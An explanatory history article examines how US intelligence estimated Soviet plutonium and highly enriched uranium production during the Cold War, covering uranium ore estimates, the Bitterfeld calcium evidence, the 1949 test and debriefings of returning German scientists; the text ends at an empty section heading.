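# How accurate were Cold War estimates of Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium production?

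## Plutonium, enriched uranium and why the United States tried to count them

From the late 1940s the Soviet Union made plutonium and highly enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons in plants that American officials could not enter. Throughout the Cold War, US intelligence agencies tried to estimate how much it had made and how much more it could make. Their conclusions appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agencies' agreed written judgments. An interagency body, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, prepared the NIE 11-2 series on the Soviet atomic energy program. The analysts had to rely on evidence they could gather from outside: supplies of uranium ore, the recollections of German scientists who had worked in the Soviet Union, photographs of reactors, a radioactive gas in the air, and the electricity flowing into enrichment plants. Russia did not disclose enough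 for outsiders to check the results until after 1991.

### Two routes to a bomb

Fissile material is the explosive in a nuclear bomb. It can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In practice, bombs use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Hydrogen bombs need it too, because only a fission explosion will ignite the fusion. *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Scientific American, 1985) notes that every nuclear weapon therefore contains at least a few kilograms. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, had a plutonium charge of 6,403 grams, according to a draft decree that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote by hand eleven days before the test (translated in part by the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2013). Kurchatov expected only about a tenth of the plutonium to fission,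 which would still release as much energy as about 10,000 tonnes of TNT.

Uranium-235 is the only fissile isotope found in nature in quantity, and it makes up just 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants separate the two isotopes to raise the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) from 20 percent upwards, and weapons use about 90 percent. Both superpowers began large-scale enrichment with gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of porous barriers in succession. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, so each barrier raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The pumping uses a great deal of electricity. According to Scientific American, three American diffusion plants made about 80 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year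 at their peak in the early 1960s.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU), which count the sorting and not the weight of metal that comes out. One kilogram of 90-percent uranium takes about 227 SWU if the plant leaves 0.2 percent uranium-235 in its waste. That leftover share is the tails assay, and it behaves like the juice left in a squeezed orange: squeeze less hard and you save effort but need more oranges. At a tails assay of 0.3 percent the same kilogram takes only 193 SWU, but the plant goes through 218 kilograms of natural uranium instead of 176. These figures follow from the standard formula for separative work,

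SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each.

Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. One of them splits another uranium-235 atom and keeps the reaction going. An atom of uranium-238 may absorb another neutron, becoming uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then plutonium-239. Operators later remove the fuel, dissolve it and extract the plutonium chemically. This step, called reprocessing, also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that fission produces in the fuel.

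Fission releases a nearly fixed amount of heat per atom, so a reactor's plutonium output is roughly proportional to its heat output. *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) gives a ratio of 0.86 grams of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt-day of heat for most American production reactors, give or take 5 percent. At that rate, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts would make enough plutonium for the first Soviet bomb in about a week. Designers of compact warheads prefer plutonium because they need much less of it than uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which guards against diversion from civilian plants, treats the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as significant.

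Plutonium production is harder to estimate because reactors can also make other materials, chiefly tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that raises the yield of a warhead. Tritium forms when lithium-6 absorbs neutrons that uranium-238 could have absorbed to make plutonium, and an outsider who knows only how much heat a reactor produced cannot tell how its operators divided the neutrons between the two. American estimates therefore used "plutonium equivalent", which is roughly the plutonium the reactors could have made if they had made nothing else. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of a US estimate from about 1961, equates 10 grams of tritium with a kilogram of plutonium, a ratio of 1 to 100. The official American ratio that von Hippel and colleagues cite is 1 to 72, so the same quantity of tritium could count for nearly 40 percent more plutonium in one calculation than in another.

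### Why the totals mattered

A country cannot build more warheads than its fissile material allows. Oleg Bukharin, a Russian-born physicist, gives this as the main reason for the effort to count Soviet material in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, written for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He writes that analysts could combine an inventory of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) with data on warhead designs to estimate the size and make-up of the Soviet arsenal. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) includes a table of such estimates. If the Soviet Union put its material into 40-kiloton weapons, it could have had 180 at the end of 1953 and 800 by the middle of 1957.

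The amount of material limits the number of warheads only for a given design, though, and improved designs can use less of it. Production was therefore relevant to the debate over a nuclear test ban. A *Special National Intelligence Estimate* written after the Soviet tests of 1958, which the State Department later published, listed more efficient use of fissionable material among the possible reasons for further Soviet testing. A ban would slow such improvements, which would presumably hurt more if material was scarce.

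The link to a production cutoff, an agreement to stop making fissile material for weapons, was more direct. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, traced the idea's history through declassified American papers. In September 1956 President Eisenhower took up a proposal from his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, to put all future production under international inspection and keep it out of weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, objected that the military would have to redo its war plans. Eisenhower went ahead, and the United States brought the idea to the United Nations in January 1957. That August the Western powers included it in an indivisible package with a suspension of nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union rejected. From 1958 the United States moved towards treating the cutoff and the test suspension separately.

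Eisenhower pressed for the cutoff again in 1960, over the objections of his defense secretary. One argument for it was that it would freeze an American lead. He also expected verification to help American intelligence by giving inspectors "broad access all through the Soviet Union". The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why Moscow should accept when the Americans had been producing for five years longer.

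The deal's value to each side depended on the ratio between the two stockpiles, and Washington knew only the size of its own. In 1961 an official panel under James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, studied the proposal. Its *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff of the Production of Fissionable Materials for Weapons*, which the State Department later printed, described the American stock as "possibly several times" the Soviet one, an imprecise basis for a treaty. The panel proposed an inspection system with about 450 technical staff and judged that it would limit Soviet cheating to about 2 percent a year of the 1963 Soviet stockpile, the size of which Washington had to estimate.

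By the late 1960s, officials were more confident that they knew where the Soviet plants were. One memorandum in the State Department's records of the cutoff debate claimed "high confidence" that the United States had identified every Soviet plant able to add significantly to the stockpile. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the United States could detect such plants. But they wrote in the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Clifford*, also in the State Department's series, that the type and rate of production "cannot be determined accurately".

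### The plants and the secrecy around them

The confidence about locations was largely justified. By 1965, in Bukharin's judgment, American intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centers of fissile material production. He lists ten closed nuclear cities, of which these six made plutonium or HEU:

| Modern name | Closed-city name | CIA name | Product | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
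| Ozersk (site of the Mayak complex) | Chelyabinsk-65, earlier Chelyabinsk-40 | Kyshtym | Plutonium | 1947 |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | Plutonium and HEU | 1949 |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | Plutonium | 1950 |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neyvinsk | HEU | 1946 |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | HEU until the late 1950s | 1947 |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | HEU | 1956 |

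The American estimates use the names Kyshtym, Tomsk and Verkh-Neyvinsk, and people still use those names when discussing the evidence. Krasnoyarsk-26 is better known by that Soviet name than as Dodonovo.

The Soviet Union worked hard to hide what went on inside the plants. The closed cities stood deep in forest and appeared on no map. Double fences surrounded them, and outsiders could not stay the night or even pick mushrooms in the zone beyond the fences. Concealment also influenced where the first plutonium complex was built. In November 1945 Kurchatov urged Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project, to move it to a lake near Kyshtym, because cooling towers at the original site would have given off telltale steam, especially in winter. The government banned flights over the plants. According to Bukharin, the first aircraft to cross the Kyshtym complex after it began work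 was the U-2 spy plane flown by Gary Powers, shortly before a Soviet missile brought it down. Natural uranium had code names such as lead, tar and bismuth, and HEU was called "moist kremnil". The names differed between plants and changed over time. Production figures had the tightest protection of all, and even a well-placed spy might have worked at Kyshtym for years without seeing a total. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop there, recalled sending off boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much was in them. Even when he was chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans, and the staff prepared every document in a single copy.

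### From an observed input to a total

With no production figures to steal, the analysts had to calculate them, and their methods, different as they look, share one form:

output = observed input × conversion factor × operating time.

The conversion factor relates what an outsider can observe to the amount of plutonium or HEU produced. For a reactor, the analyst multiplies the heat output in megawatts by the number of days at that power, then by the conversion factor, in grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. For a diffusion plant, the analyst starts with electric power and converts in two steps, from electricity to separative work and from separative work to kilograms of HEU. The same calculation applies to ore and krypton-85, except that both accumulate over the years, so the observed quantity already reflects the operating time.

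In their 1954 estimate, the CIA and the other agencies put the total power of Soviet reactors at 900 to 1,200 megawatts from early 1952 to the end of 1953. At 0.86 grams per megawatt-day, reactors of that size running every day would make between 283 and 377 kilograms of plutonium a year. If they ran 70 percent of the time, as historians have assumed the earliest American reactors did, they would make between 198 and 264 kilograms. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by enough plutonium for about 28 bombs a year, at 6.4 kilograms each. Soviet reactors may also have produced plutonium at a different rate per megawatt-day than American ones, which would widen the range further.

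Any term in the product can be wrong even when there is good evidence for the others. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants but remained very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, and so about their output. According to a survey of the Soviet complex on the Federation of American Scientists website, written after the Cold War, outsiders still did not know any of the reactors' operating power levels or capacity factors (the share of full output that a reactor achieves over time).

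The conversion factor between separative work and enriched uranium can change considerably even within one country. Von Hippel and colleagues record that the tails assay at the US diffusion plants fell to 0.163 percent in 1956 and averaged 0.32 percent between 1960 and 1964. By the formula above, a kilogram of 90-percent uranium takes about 246 SWU at the 1956 assay and 188 at the later average. Someone who knew the plants' separative work exactly, but used the 1956 assay for the early 1960s, would have underestimated their possible output by nearly a quarter.

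Errors of this kind multiply. If the input, the factor and the operating time are each 20 percent too high, the total is 73 percent too high. If two are 20 percent too high and the third is 20 percent too low, the total is only 15 percent too high, so an estimate can look fairly accurate despite three substantial errors.

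## Uranium ore as a ceiling on Soviet output

All Soviet plutonium and HEU came from uranium ore. In the late 1940s American analysts knew almost nothing about the Soviet plants, so they tried to set an upper limit on the number of bombs the Soviet Union could build from the uranium it could mine or import. To calculate this limit, an analyst estimates the available ore, converts it to uranium metal, multiplies the tons of metal by the amount of plutonium a reactor makes per ton of fuel, and divides by the amount of plutonium in one bomb.

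The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated eight weeks before the first Soviet test, followed this method. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained the figures in a cover note. The committee thought the Soviet Union had probably accumulated 1,325 tons of uranium oxide, and at most 2,150. It expected the Soviet total to reach about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957, when the mines operating in 1949 would run out. Henry Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir of his work as a CIA analyst, that analysts at the time thought 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium was a reasonable range. At that rate, 2,500 tons would yield 500 to 1,000 kilograms, enough for 78 to 156 bombs with as much plutonium as the first Soviet one.

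The range is wide because the plutonium yield depends on how long fuel stays in the reactor. The committee assumed that the Soviets, being short of uranium, would accept the risks of leaving fuel in longer and get twice as much plutonium from each ton as the Americans had. Arneson wrote that if they did not, the estimate of the maximum stockpile should come down by as much as half.

### Why the ore seemed scarce

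The belief that the Soviet Union lacked good ore owed much to General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. He also led the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he hoped to use it to control the world market in uranium ore. In a December 1945 letter, later published by the State Department, Groves wrote that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He called Russian resources "far inferior" and wrote that the Soviet Union could probably not use them unless it completely disregarded the cost. He also estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65 percent of the large low-grade deposits that might be worth developing in ten years or more if cost did not matter. He called his figures rough approximations.

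*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) explains that ore appealed to the CIA's analysts because they thought they could measure uranium from known geology, whereas Soviet secrecy had cut off the scientific papers they had hoped to follow. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. From April 1946, the Western powers also restricted exports of equipment that could help the Soviet Union produce uranium.

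Groves, who had a low opinion of both Soviet industry and Soviet ore, predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The CIA expected one much sooner, but its forecasts became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by December 1947 they doubted the Soviets could produce one before 1953.

In July 1948 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. It estimated that in 1955 the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs if it finished the first in 1953, or 50 if it finished the first in 1950, which implies about ten a year in either case. Both totals were higher than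 before because the analysts, after more reading, more talks with geologists and some new information from the field, had decided that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

By then American intelligence also had evidence that did not depend on geology. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, came forward in Berlin. He reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, which trucks took away every afternoon marked with a Soviet address. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew that German manufacturers had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into metal, and that a team of them had gone to work for the Soviets.

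They first had to rule out ordinary uses for the calcium. By mid-January 1947 they had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of it a month, distilled to remove impurities. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for all non-nuclear purposes. The purity requirement was also suspicious, because calcium used to make reactor fuel must contain almost no boron or other elements that absorb neutrons. Even traces of these can stop a reactor's chain reaction. Late in 1947 an American laboratory analyzed samples from Bitterfeld and found them good enough for nuclear use.

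A source with access to records at the Bitterfeld plant supplied documents for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Lowenhaupt recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that British intelligence already knew a ten-ton car of uranium ore was going there from Czechoslovakia every ten days. Because both materials were arriving in quantity, there was little doubt that Elektrostal had a factory making uranium metal. The British penetrated Bitterfeld so thoroughly that in 1948 they planned to have their agent spoil the fuel by adding boron to the calcium, but the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year and the agent lost his nerve.

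The analysts also used the amount of calcium to estimate uranium output. A ton of calcium can free at most about three tons of uranium from its oxide or fluoride, so 30 tons of calcium a month could yield at most about 89 tons of uranium. The analysts used a figure of up to 60 tons a month, two-thirds of that maximum, or up to 720 tons a year.

In a report of 1 June 1947, analysts compared the calcium evidence with their estimates of Soviet uranium ore. The calcium suggested that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. Two American reactors with that total power would need about 200 tons of uranium to start and 500 tons a year after that. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which the two reactors would use up in about five years. They concluded that the reserves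 could not support such a project, that the program was going badly, and that it had produced only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor.

Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris". Nobody had considered that the Soviets might have planned the project properly and that the American ore figures might be too low. Steury's more charitable explanation is that most of the analysts were scientists who trusted hard data and may have been unused to the softer evidence of covert sources. This explanation is incomplete, because the calcium evidence included shipping documents and laboratory results, while the ore figures came from prewar surveys.

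In mid-1949 the Soviet stock of distilled calcium was 680 tons, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium. The analysts' ore figures allowed for only 850 tons of uranium, or 1,320 at most. The Soviets might have been stockpiling calcium, so the difference did not prove how much uranium they had. But it should have counted against the ore estimate, because a country that could get only 850 tons of uranium would have had little reason to order calcium for nearly twice as much. The analysts still stayed close to the ore figures and assumed either a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a reactor using heavy water. They also missed that the Soviets had ordered plans for a calcium chloride plant, with the option of doubling its size, to feed calcium production on their own territory. Lowenhaupt came to think this was the important clue.

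### The test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had last circulated its forecast, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. American aircraft collected the radioactive debris on filters. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

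Even on the American figures, a shortage of ore should not have delayed a first bomb by much. A 250-megawatt reactor needed about 100 tons of uranium to start. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton of fuel, the operators would have had to process only 16 to 32 tons to get the 6.4 kilograms in the first Soviet bomb. The analysts thought 514 tons of oxide were available in June 1947. That amount contains about 436 tons of uranium, more than enough to start the reactor and produce the plutonium.

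The belief in an ore shortage did more damage by leading analysts to discount other evidence. According to Steury, they judged that the lack of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviets had gained from German scientists or espionage. The first small Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946, but analysts also thought it had started in mid- to late 1947, and they then added time for the remaining work based on American experience.

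A mistake about the type of reactor compounded the error. By July 1949 the committee had proof of a large heavy water program, and it calculated that a bomb relying on heavy water reactors alone could not be ready before mid-1951. It could not rule out a graphite reactor but had not heard even a rumor of suitable Soviet graphite. The plutonium for the first bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes.

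The test also made the 1948 stockpile figures useless, since they depended on the date of the first bomb. The agencies' 1954 estimate allowed for 180 weapons at the end of 1953, more than three times the earlier maximum for 1955. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He was referring to the ore estimates, which analysts had based entirely on prewar geology.

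### How the ceiling rose

The most serious mistake about ore was underestimating the mines of Saxony, in East Germany. In July 1949 the committee put the annual Soviet supply at 570 to 850 tons of oxide, with more than four-fifths coming from outside the Soviet Union, including 250 to 400 tons from Saxony. Arneson wrote that the Soviets were mining the deposits there so fast that they should exhaust them in about a year. A year later the mines were growing. Nuclear Risks' *Wismut region, Germany* puts the region's output at 145 tons of uranium in 1947 and more than 1,000 tons in 1950. Wismut, the company the Soviets set up to run the East German mines, mined until the end of 1990. Its *State within the GDR state* gives its total output as 216,350 tons, more than 80 times what the committee had expected the Soviet Union to obtain from all sources by 1957.

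Wismut achieved this with poor ore and an enormous workforce. In their 1954 estimate, the CIA and the other agencies wrote that most of the uranium from Eastern Europe came from ore averaging between 0.03 and 0.3 percent uranium oxide. At those grades, miners have to dig roughly 400 to 4,000 tons of ore for each ton of uranium, compared with about 2 tons at the grade Americans called high. The agencies could explain the output only by "a vast amount of hand sorting". Wismut records about 200,000 employees in 1950–51, and the CIA's *Number of Wismut A.G. Employees in 1950* (1951), an unevaluated report, gives 242,000. Annual output was about 1,000 tons, or only 4 or 5 kilograms of uranium per worker. At that rate, about 3,000 to 8,000 people would have had to work for a year to produce the uranium needed to make the plutonium for one bomb.

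Groves had mentioned this possibility in 1945, when he made an exception for a government that disregarded the cost. Uranium reserves include only the deposits that geologists have found and that somebody thinks are concentrated enough to be worth mining. The analysts relied on surveys from before anyone wanted uranium for bombs, and they judged the deposits by what American industry, which had access to far richer ore, would have mined. Both choices made the limit too low. According to Steury, the Soviets were also mining deposits in the Urals by 1946 for which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

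By 1954 the agencies had raised their figures drastically. They estimated that East Germany alone had supplied enough ore for 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal by the end of 1953, and that other sources might have supplied as much again. The East German figure looks plausible, at least at the lower end. If output grew steadily between 1947 and 1950, the mines had produced about 2,000 tons by the end of 1950. To reach the estimated total by the end of 1953, they would have needed to average between 2,700 and 4,300 tons a year, which is less than their 45-year average of 4,800.

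According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, a US estimate from about 1961, the Soviets had probably obtained around 130,000 tons of recoverable uranium by the end of 1960, more than they needed to produce fissile material. In 1954 the agencies had expected Soviet reactors to reach 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts in 1957. At the American rate of about one ton of uranium per megawatt a year, 130,000 tons could have fueled reactors of that size for more than 50 years. Enrichment would have used some of the uranium, but the supply was so large that it no longer set a useful limit on Soviet output.

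The Soviets may still have been short of uranium. Bukharin (1996) writes in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* that the shortage remained a major constraint until large new mining centers opened in the 1960s and early 1970s. This is hard to reconcile with the American estimate from about 1961, unless the Soviets wanted to produce more than the Americans thought.

Bukharin's reconstruction also suggests that the old conversion factor was roughly right. He estimates that the Soviet Union used about 410,000 tons of natural uranium to make 177 tons of plutonium for weapons, or about 430 grams per ton, just above the range Lowenhaupt gives for 1949. But Bukharin concludes that the Soviets made nearly all their HEU from uranium that still contained 0.667 percent uranium-235 after use in plutonium reactors. Because the same ore could supply both materials, an analyst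 who divided it between plutonium and HEU would have set the limit too low even with the correct tonnage.

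## What German scientists returning from the Soviet Union revealed

Several hundred Germans and Austrians worked in the Soviet atomic program while American analysts were estimating Soviet uranium ore supplies from prewar geological data. Some knew how the Soviets made uranium metal, and others had designed parts for the enrichment plants. Most went home in 1954 and 1955, after British and American intelligence had spent years preparing to question them.

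### Who they were and what they could see

The Soviets started collecting German equipment and scientists almost as soon as the war in Europe ended. The Moscow Times (2019), describing papers that Russia's state nuclear company had just released, mentions an order from Beria dated 15 May 1945 to move German equipment to a Soviet laboratory. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) puts the number of scientists and technicians recruited for atomic work at about 400. Some volunteered, while the Soviets coerced others into five-year contracts. The Soviets also searched prisoner-of-war camps for men with technical training, who became laboratory assistants. The main groups worked at six sites:

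| Site | Leading German | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Sinop, near Sukhumi on the Black Sea | Manfred von Ardenne | Uranium enrichment by several methods |
| Agudzeri, near Sukhumi | Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics | Uranium enrichment and measuring instruments |
| Elektrostal, east of Moscow | Nikolaus Riehl | Uranium metal |
| Obninsk, southwest of Moscow | Heinz Pose | Research and power reactors |
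| Sungul, in the Urals near Kyshtym | Hans Born | Biological effects of radiation |
| Moscow | Max Volmer | Heavy water |

The Soviets did not let the German scientists work on weapons or plutonium production, and tried to keep them from learning about the production plants. Guards accompanied them whenever they left their compounds. According to the CIA, the Soviets also set up all-Soviet teams to work on the same problems. These teams received the Germans' results but seldom shared their own.

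Sometimes the Soviet scientists withheld even basic help. In late 1947, part of von Ardenne's group moved to a Leningrad factory with a 200-ton magnet, which they needed to separate isotopes electromagnetically. The magnet was badly adjusted, which spoiled their results. Returnees told the CIA that a Soviet specialist named Vekshinskiy knew this and said nothing, then took one of the group's devices and got good results with it on his own magnet.

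The Soviets made exceptions when a plant needed German help. Werner Schuetze, at Agudzeri, built mass spectrometers, instruments that measure how much of each isotope a sample contains. The first one he built for the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk left in late 1948, and he visited the plant in 1949.

### Letters, weather and train timetables

British and American intelligence began intercepting the scientists' letters home in 1946. Lowenhaupt recalls that the letters were far more useful than trying to penetrate institutes in East Germany. In early 1947, four German scientists who had visited the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West. One of them, Adolf Krebs, reported that Hertz was working on isotope separation at Sukhumi and that Riehl was making uranium metal at Elektrostal. After that, the Soviets censored the mail strictly and gave every letter the same return address,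 a post office box in Moscow.

The US Army Security Agency intercepted most of the letters, and British analysts did the detailed comparison. The aim was to know who had worked on what by the time the scientists came home. Lowenhaupt writes that in 1951 the agencies extended this approach to all German scientists in the Soviet Union, under the name Operation Dragon. Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (2018) dates the program to the late 1940s and describes a second part, Dragon Return, which secretly encouraged scientists who had gone back to East Germany to defect. The British invented both names, and the Americans apparently used them too, rather than having their own name for the joint program.

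The censors removed place names from the letters but left in domestic news. If three people mentioned the same outbreak of scarlet fever, they probably lived at the same site. Members of Born's group, which had disappeared from Elektrostal in 1948, wrote a great deal about the weather. British analysts compared their descriptions with Soviet weather charts for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals, around Sverdlovsk, matched all the descriptions.

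A letter from Rintelen helped analysts narrow down the group's location further. He had spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow, and reached a large town on the 12th. The next evening he traveled five more hours by train and two by bus. The analysts checked train timetables and found that an afternoon train from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym fitted best. In 1951 they placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, and returning prisoners later confirmed that it had been at Sungul.

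Postmarks could be false, so the analysts also wanted independent evidence that the scientists were really at Sukhumi. A Miss Verena Weber provided it in a letter to her aunt describing the solar eclipse of 30 June 1954. She wrote that 97 percent of the sun was covered. The US Naval Observatory calculated slightly more than 97 percent for Sukhumi, and its times roughly matched hers.

### Questioning the returnees

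The last large group of prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists began to return in mid-1954. The scientists followed from March 1955, most to East Germany, whose government had made its own preparations for their return. Its *Report on the Specialists returning from the Soviet Union* (1954) drew on conversations with 100 of them in Sukhumi and Moscow and covered their links with the West. In *Return of the German Specialists from the Soviet Union*, Zeiler (1955) describes welcoming von Ardenne's group with a large lunch and accompanying them by train to Dresden.

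Von Ardenne, Hertz and Volmer did not respond to Western approaches, but many people who had worked under them did, so the interviewers could ask several people about the same laboratory. The CIA organized the results by site, in a summary report and five supplements, and noted where the accounts conflicted.

Witnesses gave the CIA drawings of the apparatus Hertz used in his own experiments, but the drawings all differed in some major point, and each witness admitted to being unsure when questioned further. The analysts could not establish exactly what method he had used. But all the witnesses seemed certain that it had never separated uranium well enough for an industrial plant. That was more useful for estimating production than knowing the exact method, although a plant could still have used a method that none of them had seen.

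The interviewers could also compare testimony with older records. Members of Born's group, who did not know about the reactor site near Kyshtym, said that the radioactive liquid they worked with came from a place called Teche. According to Lowenhaupt, the analysts' files listed Teche as a village that had disappeared from an official Soviet directory in 1950, and it lay inside the area that earlier prisoners had identified as the reactor site.

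Returnees without technical training were less reliable about what a plant did. In 1949, one told American interrogators about a site at Chirchik, near Tashkent, that had six brick buildings, each 540 feet long, and was rumored to be connected with atomic energy. The site was a heavy water plant, according to the Wilson Center.

### Riehl and uranium metal

Nikolaus Riehl had directed research at the Auer company, which made uranium metal for the German wartime program. He took about a dozen colleagues to Elektrostal. They first heated uranium oxide with calcium, but the metal this produced was not pure enough. They succeeded when they replaced the oxide with uranium tetrafluoride. Each batch gave a 40-kilogram lump, and by mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of metal a month.

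The CIA concluded that the Germans had probably brought Soviet metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. Even if their help had advanced the first bomb by a full year, it would explain only about a quarter of the gap between the 1949 test and the date the CIA had considered most probable.

Riehl defected to the West when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize, and Lowenhaupt writes that Riehl and others described the uranium processes exhaustively. But the Germans had finished their basic work by mid-1946 and stayed only as consultants until 1949, when most of them moved to Sungul. A ton a month was also far too little for a large reactor. At that rate, the 100 tons that the Americans calculated for a 250-megawatt reactor would have taken more than eight years to produce. The agencies thought the first Soviet production reactor had started in 1948, so output must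 have grown considerably by then.

Riehl's evidence gave the analysts a date, a process and an early rate of production, but not the amount of metal the Soviets were making in 1955. The agencies had already raised their estimate of uranium supplies in 1954, before he came back. Lowenhaupt credits the Germans with making it possible to interpret later photographs of the uranium metal plants, but he does not connect Riehl with any change in the estimated tonnage.

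### The barrier and "Kefirstadt"

The returnees changed the picture of enrichment more. In 1952 and 1953 the CIA had learned that Soviet purchasing offices in Berlin were obtaining several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year, and that at least one shipment had gone to a warehouse used by the atomic program. Analysts thought the mesh could only be used in the porous barriers of a gaseous diffusion plant.

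In 1954 a returning prisoner named von Maydell confirmed this. He reported that a group at Sinop under the chemist Adolf Thiessen had developed a barrier of nickel powder on a nickel mesh backing, and he knew the technical details. The CIA later concluded that the barrier had been in full production by the end of 1949. The Soviets had designed the first barrier at Verkh-Neyvinsk without any known German help, and parts of that plant were operating in 1948.

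Some of the scientists who returned in 1955 had helped set up a barrier factory at Elektrostal. They knew how much mesh workers lost in cutting and manufacture, which let analysts convert square feet of mesh into square feet of finished barrier. Analysts still could not calculate kilograms of HEU from the barrier area alone, because a diffusion plant's output also depends on gas pressure and how long the barriers last. Some of the mesh might also have gone into replacements or a stockpile.

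Several prisoners knew that Germans from Sukhumi had visited the plant, but they knew the place only by its nickname, "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk that people drank there. The analysts thought the most likely site was Nizhnaya Tura, which had a large new power station. In 1955 the scientists identified Kefirstadt as Verkh-Neyvinsk.

This correction mattered because anyone estimating enrichment from electricity must know which plant a power station supplies. It left the analysts without an explanation for Nizhnaya Tura, which Lowenhaupt presumed sent its power south to Verkh-Neyvinsk. According to Bukharin's later list, Nizhnaya Tura also made HEU until the late 1950s, so identifying the plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk had not established what Nizhnaya Tura was doing.

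### Barwich and the missing constants

Heinz Barwich, a physicist at Agudzeri, probably knew more than von Maydell about how the diffusion plants performed. He worked on the theory of cascades, the long chains of stages through which the gas passes. He studied how to arrange the stages, the best dimensions for the barriers and how much efficiency a plant loses to corrosion. He apparently showed the Soviets that they did not need to control every stage as strictly as they had first believed, which saved them many thousands of instruments.

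Barwich needed figures from the real plant to do these calculations, and the CIA believed that the Soviets had given him many of them. Such figures could have helped analysts estimate how much enriched uranium a plant made from the electricity it used. But Barwich went to East Germany in 1955. When American nuclear experts and a naval intelligence official had dinner with him at a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he said he had promised the Soviets he would keep his knowledge secret. The Americans pressed him on a point of diffusion technology and then, as Burr recounts, had to change the subject to relieve the tension.

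He did not defect until September 1964, during a conference in Geneva, although East German intelligence later concluded that he had been in touch with the CIA by 1962. His classified work at Agudzeri had ended in 1952, so even a complete account given when he defected would have described the plants as they were about twelve years earlier.

### The cooling-off period

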